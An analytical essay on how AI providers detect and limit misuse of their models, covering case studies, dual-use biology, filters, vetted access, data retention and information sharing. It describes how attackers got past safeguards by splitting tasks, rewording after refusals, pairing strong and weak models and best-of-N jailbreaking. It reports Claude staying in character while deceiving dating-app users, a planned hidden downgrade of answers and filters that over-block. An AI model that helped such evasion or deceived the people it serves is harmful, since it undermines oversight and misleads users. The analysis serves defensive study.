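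Anthropic shares some findings with outsiders. In the first half of 2025, it reported 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of child abuse material. When Anthropic breaks up a larger operation, it shares what it learned with authorities and other companies where appropriate, and sometimes contacts the victims. For instance, a social media company that receives a list of fake profiles can remove accounts that Anthropic can't.

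Reviews also help improve the filters. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarised each account's behaviour, then updated Claude's classifiers to detect the highest-risk users and extended its probes to cover signs of high-risk behaviour. The most dangerous users now stood out by orchestration, meaning how they organised AI to carry out an attack, rather than by technical skill. Orchestration is hard for a filter to detect because it shows over many steps and often many sessions, while a filter has to decide on the current answer.

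### What gave the operations away

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published case studies of operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They cover hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, weapons, biology and the copying of models. The clues that exposed these operations, or connected their parts, varied widely.

Sometimes users revealed who they were in what they wrote. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the people behind three Iranian accounts used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from. They then told Claude where they were and which institutions they worked for. Anthropic used these remarks, official footers on their documents and public information about the people involved to trace the accounts to three state propaganda bodies. The accounts had produced campaign plans, lists of targets and a system of fake personas. Users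 have a reason to disclose such details, because a model gives more useful help when the prompt explains what the work is for.

Later reviews can also match Claude's output to material outside the conversation. Four accounts were using Claude as an editorial desk for Russian state media, and one Sputnik Africa post on X was identical to text Claude had written. No filter could have used that match, because the post appeared only after Claude had responded.

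Shared templates are more useful when an operator keeps changing accounts. One person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. A program called fake_news_3.py requested the same batch each time: 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which is what 100 batches would produce. Anthropic says only that its internal investigations found the operation, but a format this rigid would link the accounts however often the operator switched. A somewhat more careful operator could easily have had the program vary the numbers.

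In another case, the connecting evidence was on the public web. A single Claude account was writing for about 70 news sites that looked like independent local newsrooms in different countries. Their owner had registered the domains from France within a ten-week period and hosted all the sites behind one deployment, which let investigators connect them to the account and to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. A review of Claude's traffic alone would have found only one customer who wanted a lot of political articles rewritten.

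Account data was more useful against model copying. Anthropic used it to trace the three campaigns, which involved about 24,000 accounts, to particular laboratories. Anthropic's September cases include further accusations of copying, against Moonshot and DeepSeek among others, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Khilar notes that Google has also reported a copying campaign against it, with more than 100,000 prompts. Some of the campaigns against Claude relayed real users' requests, so the provider has to rely on how the accounts connect.

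Account data can also point to the wrong person. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen access keys. The attacker's software switched between keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. A provider that looked up an account would have found a legitimate customer. To detect the misuse, it would have needed to notice that the customer's behaviour had changed.

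Anthropic found an operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian influence. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital, was producing daily material for a radio station, and most of it looked on the surface like the work of an ordinary local journalist. But the traffic did contain warning signs. The user had asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and when Claude refused, the user switched to anonymous sources. In a Malaysian case, the operator also responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording and kept building toward the same capability. An offline review could look for refusals followed by a softer version of the same request, since the second request often shows that the first was not a misunderstanding.

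Recognising the best-known attack required combining many sessions, because the attackers had divided the work into tasks that looked innocent one at a time. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a suspected state-sponsored group had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. AI CERTs reports that the agent carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, but that some researchers urged caution because there was little independent confirmation.

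By September 2026, Anthropic was finding that every class of attacker it investigated worked in the same way. One group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, included two undergraduates and targeted about fifty organisations. A lead agent divided the work among many other agents, and the group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions from one session to the next. Saving this material made the attacks easier to resume but probably also easier to investigate, because sessions that load the same target list are much simpler to connect than sessions that share only a general subject.

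### Who gets caught, and when

Many of these operations had already done serious harm by the time Anthropic stopped them:

| Operation | How far it got |
|---|---|
| French-speaking hacktivist | Inside at least 14 of 42 targets, with an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data taken |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group | More than a terabyte taken from one technology provider |
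| Russian espionage group | More than 300,000 identity records taken from one North African agency |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles published, with little sign of real readers |
| Bangladeshi fake-news operator | At least 1,500 headlines written, with no sign of a wider audience |

Speed explains much of the difference between the first three rows and the last two. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An overnight review would find that attack after it was over, and could at best protect the next victim. Propaganda takes longer to do damage because it has to find an audience. Anthropic may also see it earlier than a social media company can, while the operators are still planning the campaign and writing the posts. In several cases it banned the operators'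 accounts before their campaigns had built a following. But a lot of propaganda fails even when nobody intervenes, so the small audiences are only weak evidence that the reviews prevented harm.

The cases are also an unusual selection. Anthropic says that they "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It could also choose only from the operations it had caught. Suppose that careless people run 50 out of 100 operations and careful people run the other 50, and that reviews catch 80% of the careless operations and 10% of the careful ones. The provider would catch 40 careless operations and five careful ones. Almost nine in ten of its case studies would then be about careless people, although they ran only half of the operations.

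Real cases fit this pattern. The Iranian users named their institutions, and one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates exposed the address of a server used in the thefts. The published cases would look much the same whether or not more careful groups were working undetected. Apart from one case of copying, none of the published cases involved Claude's Fable or Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may well be the reason, or the people who can get past those safeguards may also be good at avoiding detection.

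When a provider retrains its filters on the accounts it has caught, the filters learn mostly about mistakes that reviewers already recognise. Outside tips are valuable partly because they don't depend on the provider's own monitors. Researchers who follow Russian influence in Africa, for example, had other ways of finding a radio station's scriptwriter, and they led Anthropic to an account whose output mostly read like ordinary local news.

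## What happens when the text does not reveal the user's intent?

Sometimes the wording of a request is enough to identify misuse. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator building surveillance malware, but that its safeguards did less well once the operator split the work into ordinary web development tasks.

In other cases, as with the question about a web server, people with opposite aims need the same information. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Researchers isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a blood pressure drug. Anthropic gives both as examples of dual-use work, which can serve beneficial or harmful ends.

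Asking users about their purpose doesn't solve the problem, because a liar can give the same reason as an honest researcher, and even an honest answer may be wrong. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so even a perfect lie detector would have cleared them.

### Five cases from biology

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. It withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, and did not claim that anyone intended harm.

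The classifiers treated the three cases differently. They blocked a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. A bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with two of the weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked such work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the findings could also help someone strengthen one.

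The last two projects, on venoms and toxins, went ahead with little interference. This was by design, because the biology classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and the people on these projects were experts studying new compounds that might become medicines.

Much of what worried Anthropic lay outside the science. The first application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. In one of the toxin projects, the researcher told Claude to be vague in progress reports about what the materials were. The users had also got around Anthropic's regional blocks.

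None of this proves much about intent. Any scientist in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude, whatever the research is for. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, by Dustin Volz of the New York Times, quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that the company doesn't know whether the first project "was meant to be weaponised". Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the findings before publication, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, which goes well beyond what Anthropic concluded. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the findings "met some skepticism".

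Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential, so the figure is not a count of weapons programmes.

### When is an answer worth the risk?

A provider that can't tell who is asking can still weigh the average effect of answering. Let p be the share of people sending a request who would misuse the answer, H the harm that the answer adds in each such case, and B the benefit to each legitimate user. Answering does more good than harm if

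(1 − p) × B > p × H

Suppose helping one malicious user does 1,000 times as much harm as helping one legitimate user does good. Answering is then worthwhile as long as fewer than about one user in 1,000 is malicious. If the harm is a million times the benefit, the limit is about one in a million.

This is the providers' case for stricter filters on stronger models. H includes only harm that the attacker could not have done without the model, so even for an identical request, it is small for a weak model and may be very large for a strong one. In Anthropic's tests, its 2025 models fell well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and the company's assessments indicate that it could give a malicious user significant help that is unavailable elsewhere.

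Critics reply that the provider should have to prove this. In Cremieux Recueil's *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026), an anonymous biologist argues that all technology is dual-use and that Anthropic has to show why the balance of harm and benefit is different here. The biologist warns that otherwise restrictions will block legitimate research.

The objection has some force, because nobody knows the value of p or H for these requests. Anthropic describes the evidence about its current models as uncertain and its restrictions as a precaution. If H may be enormous and p is unknown, the formula can justify blocking almost anything. But waiting for proof could mean waiting until an attack happens, and the harm may be irreversible.

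### Blocking a topic or using a weaker model

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its broad biology filters caught even trivial questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the system switched to a weaker model when asked "What is protein?" a day after the announcement. Fable answered the question normally by the time the article appeared.

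Anthropic had expected such mistakes. It says the alternative was to delay Fable for everyone, including people with no interest in biology, by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

The retrained classifier that Anthropic introduced in August lets through many more questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and allows doctors more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model. The 85% drop in biology blocks therefore helped patients and students much more than professional biologists, for whom Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable.

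The cybersecurity filters changed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in its programming tool, Claude Code. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though it still may not write code to exploit them. Anthropic had trained a classifier to prevent such searches three months earlier. Both the 85% and the 60% are relative reductions, so they don't show what share of harmless requests the filters still stop.

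Falling back to a weaker model is gentler than refusing, but it still lowers performance. On the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while the same model with looser safeguards scored 60.9%. In November, the equivalent gap for version 5.2 on a test of scientific computing was 0.7 percentage points. The tests differ, so the smaller gap isn't evidence that the filters improved.

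The protection also depends on how weak the fallback model is. It worked in the bird flu case, where the researcher had to make do with old models. But in August, Fable was sending its biology questions to Opus 5, the model that drafted the smallpox-related application in an hour. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6% on a protein design test, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, the restricted model released only in September. As the weaker models catch up, the fallback protects mainly through whatever filters those models have.

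### The hidden downgrade

Anthropic had planned a different response when users seemed to be asking for help developing frontier language models. Fable would give them subtly worse answers without telling them. The plan was on page 13 of the system card, the document that describes a new model and its tests. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile".

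A hidden safeguard is harder for attackers to work around because they can't tell when it has acted, but honest users can't tell either. Academics testing a model would not have known whether it was weak or had been deliberately weakened, and critics said the secrecy made it hard to trust any of Anthropic's releases.

Anthropic backed down the day after the announcement. It kept the restriction but made it visible, openly routing such requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Its broader approach did not change, and Understanding AI still judged Fable's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

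### Fuller access for vetted users

A provider can also gather evidence about the user before answering, which lowers p. Anthropic released the model behind Fable 5 in two forms from the start. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of vetted partners could use it. Anthropic has since set up application programmes for later versions, and OpenAI has programmes of its own:

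| Programme | What members get | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Claude models with looser cybersecurity filters | Organisations, and individuals for defensive work only |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Claude models with looser biology filters | Vetted life-science professionals |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind programme | A separate model for life-science research | Qualified organisations, at first only in the US and since September 2026 worldwide |
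| OpenAI's Special Access Program | More detailed answers in dual-use areas | Selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI |

The main difference is that Anthropic loosens the filters on a general model, while OpenAI also offers a specialised one. Keeping a specialised model away from the public helps only if the public models are much less capable. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), Rosalind beat the general model GPT-5.4 on only six of 11 kinds of research task. The filters on OpenAI's general models therefore still matter.

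OpenAI asks applicants for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and for a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. These requirements are reasonable, but the scientists in Anthropic's September cases might have met several of them. The bird flu researcher, for example, worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. Vetting would exclude such people mainly through judgments about their country or employer, and it would also exclude legitimate researchers who have no institution to vouch for them.

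AI companies still monitor the members of their access programmes. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims, but its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* still blocks help with weaponization and monitors for abuse. Anthropic normally requires members of its cybersecurity programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

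### Allowing the request and watching what accumulates

The remaining option is to answer and keep monitoring the user's requests. This suits work whose purpose may become clearer over time, as in the toxin project, where the request for vague progress reports was more informative about the user's intent than the science was.

The same approach applies outside biology. A China-based studio used Claude to play the people on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the way the apps made money. The scale and the advertising made the purpose clear, and neither was in the conversation. (In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude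 did note the harm in its private reasoning but stayed in character.)

A provider can monitor usage only if it has data to examine. Many businesses pay for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their traffic. They often have good reasons, such as protecting confidential client records. The platform behind the mosquito-borne virus application used such a service to hide its researchers' requests. Anthropic now keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, with exemptions for some customers, and is introducing the scheme that stores monitored data with the customer.

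The other cost is delay. Anthropic could ban the account behind the smallpox-related application, but the user already had the finished text.

### When a whole group comes under suspicion

If the provider can't tell good users from bad ones by the text, it has to rely on other information, such as the user's country, employer, network or resemblance to other accounts. These are all facts about groups, so acting on them will affect innocent members.

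Suppose four of the 200 people who use a model at a research institute are working on weapons, compared with one in 10,000 users in another population. A user at the institute is then 200 times as likely to be dangerous, which is a strong reason to look at the institute more closely. But banning everyone there would punish 196 innocent people. Even Anthropic's 30-day search, which concentrated on suspect institutions, found mostly ordinary science.

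A provider could use group evidence to decide whom to investigate, but require evidence about the individual before imposing a penalty. This would protect innocent users well, but some campaigns would escape. In the hardest cases that Khilar studied, no account looked suspicious by itself, so a provider following this rule could never penalize anyone.

A better compromise is to match the restriction to the strength of the evidence. In its distillation cases, Anthropic required identity verification from accounts that showed signs of abuse, according to The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*. Verification takes an honest customer a few minutes but is much harder for someone running thousands of fake accounts. It is less fair to people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, or who live where the provider offers no service.

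Sending a request to a less capable model is also easier to justify on weak evidence than closing an account, because the user keeps most of the service and the provider can reverse the decision immediately.

### Review and appeal

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators review suspicious activity and try to establish who is behind it before the company bans the accounts. Most bans don't get that much attention because there are too many of them, but users can appeal.

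An appeal can correct a plain mistake, such as a ban for a question about protein. Dual-use cases are harder because the filter may have worked as intended. When a virologist's question is sent to an Opus model, the restriction is deliberate, so the practical remedy is to apply for vetted access. Independent security researchers can apply to Anthropic's cybersecurity programme as individuals, but only for the defensive tier.

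A human reviewer who reads the same transcript as the classifier will face the same ambiguity. Review is more useful when the user can add new evidence, such as confirmation from an employer or approval from a biosafety committee. To do that, the user has to know what the provider suspects. The provider will find this hardest to explain to a user whose activity was flagged for resembling a campaign, because it can't show them the other accounts without exposing strangers' data or helping the attackers.

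## What lies outside one provider's view?

A provider can monitor only the traffic to its own models. An operator who wants thirty pieces of a program could request ten from each of three companies, or write the most incriminating pieces with a model running on a private computer. Each company would then have only part of the evidence.

### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a filter on individual answers can't guarantee safety even if it never makes a mistake. They describe the filter as a rule, f, and a set of permitted texts, P:

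f(x) = x if x is in P, and otherwise a refusal

A harmful text, w, consists of parts, e(1) to e(n), and a structure, S, that combines them:

w = S(e(1), …, e(n))

Every part of w can be in P even though w is not. For instance, both backup software and ransomware use code that encrypts files. If the user requests each part in a new conversation and assembles them afterwards, the filter never receives w. The provider could forbid the parts too, but they can be divided further, down to single letters, which a model must be able to produce to be useful.

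The argument holds even for a model that is allowed to give only two answers. A user could treat one as 0 and the other as 1, and extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 16,000 answers, so this matters more as a proof about guarantees than as a practical attack. The argument also assumes that no check on the user's instructions stops the process.

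In practice, the user has to know the structure and which parts to ask for. Someone who asks a model to spell out a text letter by letter, for example, must already have the text. Splitting therefore probably helps an expert who wants to save labour more than it helps a novice.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring, instead of relying on ever better classifiers. Providers have since adopted both measures, but a provider that reviews an account's earlier requests can't see the requests that the same user sent to another company.

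### Combining a strong model with a weak one

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) measured what an attacker gains by using two models. The attacker gives the difficult but harmless part of a task to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful part to a weaker model that seldom refuses.

In one test, the attacker wanted working code with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers used 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each. In another, the attacker wanted scripts for 130 hacking tasks. GPT-4 judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The table gives the results for three of the weaker models:

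| Task | Weak model | Alone, one prompt | Alone, task split up | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Flawed code | Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 8.5% | 21.5% |

Claude 3 Opus alone never produced the flawed code and succeeded on less than 2% of the hacking scripts, mostly because it refused. Splitting the task without a second model made little difference or lowered the success rate, so the improvement came from combining the models.

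The jump from about 3% to 43% is the best-known result, but it comes from the pair of models that gained the most. Mixtral, which could already write flawed code about a quarter of the time, gained only six percentage points. A language model also wrote the tasks, and no security expert checked the code. The exact rates are out of date, since all these models date from 2023 or early 2024. But the success rate generally rose when either model was stronger, so Jones and colleagues expected the risk to grow.

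When someone splits a harmful task between a strong model and a weak one, neither company's monitor would have much useful evidence. The strong model's provider receives a request for ordinary code and returns it. The weak model's provider, if there is one, may receive an openly harmful request and could flag it, but would not know which model had done the difficult part. Testing each model separately before release also misses this kind of misuse, and every new model from any company creates new combinations.

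### Models that no provider watches

The weak models in those tests had open weights, meaning anyone could download their trained parameters. A company that hosts such a model can monitor its use like any other provider. A person who runs it on private hardware has no provider to monitor them or close their account, and they can switch off any filter. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing. In the division of labour that Jones and colleagues tested, the weak model does the harmful part, so if the attacker runs it privately, the clearest evidence of misuse stays on their computer.

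Open models are no longer very weak. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity.

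If these gaps last, filters on a closed model mostly delay attackers. Hacking help that a provider blocks today may be available from an unmonitored model in about half a year. The delay is still useful if software companies use it to fix the flaws that the new models can find.

A strong open model also gives an attacker less reason to use a closed one. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the open model GLM-5 did as well alone as with disguised helpers. An attacker with such a model might send nothing to a monitored provider.

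### Traffic that the provider does not keep

Some traffic passes through a provider's own models but leaves little to review. Under a traditional zero-retention agreement, filters still check each request, but reviewers have no texts to compare later.

Even under these agreements, Anthropic keeps the verdicts of its safety classifiers, and its *API and data retention* allows it to keep a flagged conversation for up to two years. It can therefore notice when a customer's requests are repeatedly flagged, but it can't go back and review thirty requests that looked harmless when they arrived.

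Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and covers Fable, Mythos and future models of similar ability. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. A few failed attempts look unremarkable, but the pattern is easy to recognise across hundreds of them.

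Many banks, law firms and other regulated businesses could not accept the new rule because adding another company that stores sensitive data meant notifying their clients and changing contracts. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had expected the rule to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", and had seen a risk to its business if competitors did not adopt it too. OpenAI continued to offer zero retention on its most advanced models.

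In September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which opened as a public beta on 23 November. Eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention until the safeguards were ready, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. For almost three months, the company therefore went without stored traffic from some of the customers whose traffic it had said it needed to store.

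### Monitoring records in the customer's storage

The new system separates the monitoring from the custody of the data:

1. The usual filters check each request in real time.
2. The system writes encrypted records to the customer's own cloud storage, where they stay for 30 days. They can include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning.
3. Automated software scans the records for patterns across requests, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs of stolen access keys, and agents that exceed their instructions.
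4. When it finds something, it opens a "Safety Case" with the category of harm and the identifiers of the suspicious transcripts, but not their text.
5. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, which receives only metadata about the case.

The customer controls the encryption keys, but Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the customer's staff can't read the sealed records directly. Reviewers presumably have to look up the conversations in the customer's own logs or open the records through some controlled process.

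The system recovers much of what zero retention loses, especially when the customer is the victim. If an alert points to a stolen access key, the security team can check with the employee it belongs to. The team can also find out whether somebody authorised a test of the company's defences, which a reviewer at Anthropic often couldn't tell from the transcript.

Attackers may still evade detection by spreading their requests over time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic has not disclosed how much time the monitor examines at once. Even if it examines all 30 days of stored logs, an attacker who requests one piece of a thirty-piece program every three days will have only about ten pieces in storage at any time.

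Campaigns that use several customers' accounts may also be harder to find. If the software scans each customer's records separately, it can't group similar requests from different businesses. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. Comparing conversations across those platforms would be harder still.

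Anthropic also learns less from what the system finds, because it promises not to train its models or classifiers on the stored data. A new jailbreak in that data can't be added directly to the training set for the next filter.

The arrangement doesn't cover some features. This is mainly a privacy problem, because Anthropic keeps uploaded files and some other data under its ordinary rules. It doesn't necessarily leave a gap in Anthropic's monitoring. Batch processing is unavailable, so customers can't use it to avoid the scans.

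### What depends on the customer

The customer needs staff to handle the alerts. A large bank already has people for this, but a smaller business may not. Abdullahi reports that the team has seven days to respond, which is far too long for an attack that is over in a few hours. Real-time filters or the customer's own rapid response would have to stop that kind of attack.

The arrangement is weakest when the customer is the adversary. The life-science platform that used a zero-retention service to hide its researchers' requests would have been reviewing its own conduct, and could have marked every alert as a false alarm.

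Metz reports that Anthropic receives an alert whenever the customer does, but can't open the related data. Suppose a customer closes twenty alerts about biological weapons in a month and calls them all mistakes. Anthropic could demand an explanation or end the contract, but it could not read the conversations to check whether the customer was lying. Restricting the system to eligible organisations makes such a customer less likely but does not remove the problem.

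Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a similar system that OpenAI is working on. Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the prompts or answers. OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide the text from the company even while its model processes it. Any monitor that reads the text would then have to run inside the same protected environment as the model.

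### Sharing warnings

Companies can recover some of the missing evidence by warning one another, as Anthropic does after breaking up some larger operations. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members, who include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Most of what they exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often one company's warning has led another to an attacker.

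A warning between companies is most useful when at least one of them has clear evidence. If a company that hosts a weak model catches someone making an openly harmful request, it could share the payment or network details so that a stronger model's provider can look for the same person among its own users. The stronger model's provider would have had no reason to send a warning, because it received only harmless requests. If the weak model runs on private hardware, no company sees the harmful request, so none has evidence to share.

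US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the national clearinghouse, but many other reports to government are voluntary. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, says that Anthropic referred two Claude conversations to police within six weeks and had published no threshold for doing so. One allegedly involved a threat against the company's chief executive. Government bodies also test safeguards before an attack happens. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes such work with American and British institutes. This testing helps the company find weaknesses in its defences, but not suspicious users.

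Privacy law generally makes it easier to share technical details than conversations. The US Stored Communications Act, where it applies, restricts the disclosure of message contents but has exceptions for emergencies that threaten life and for protecting the service. It lets companies share account records more freely with other businesses than with the government. It is less clear how far the law covers conversations with an AI model. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation recognises network security and fraud prevention as possible grounds for using personal data, but a company may share only what it needs for that purpose.

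Competition law doesn't prohibit rivals from discussing threats. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave such sharing explicit legal protection, but Congress wrote it to expire after ten years unless renewed. The act covers cybersecurity threats, so companies have less certainty about sharing evidence of propaganda or weapons research.

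AI companies that warn each other about misuse run a greater legal risk if they also exchange prices or product plans, or agree to refuse the same customer. A shared blacklist would also spread one company's mistaken bans to the others. A company that receives a warning therefore has a legal and a practical reason to check its own evidence before it closes an account.
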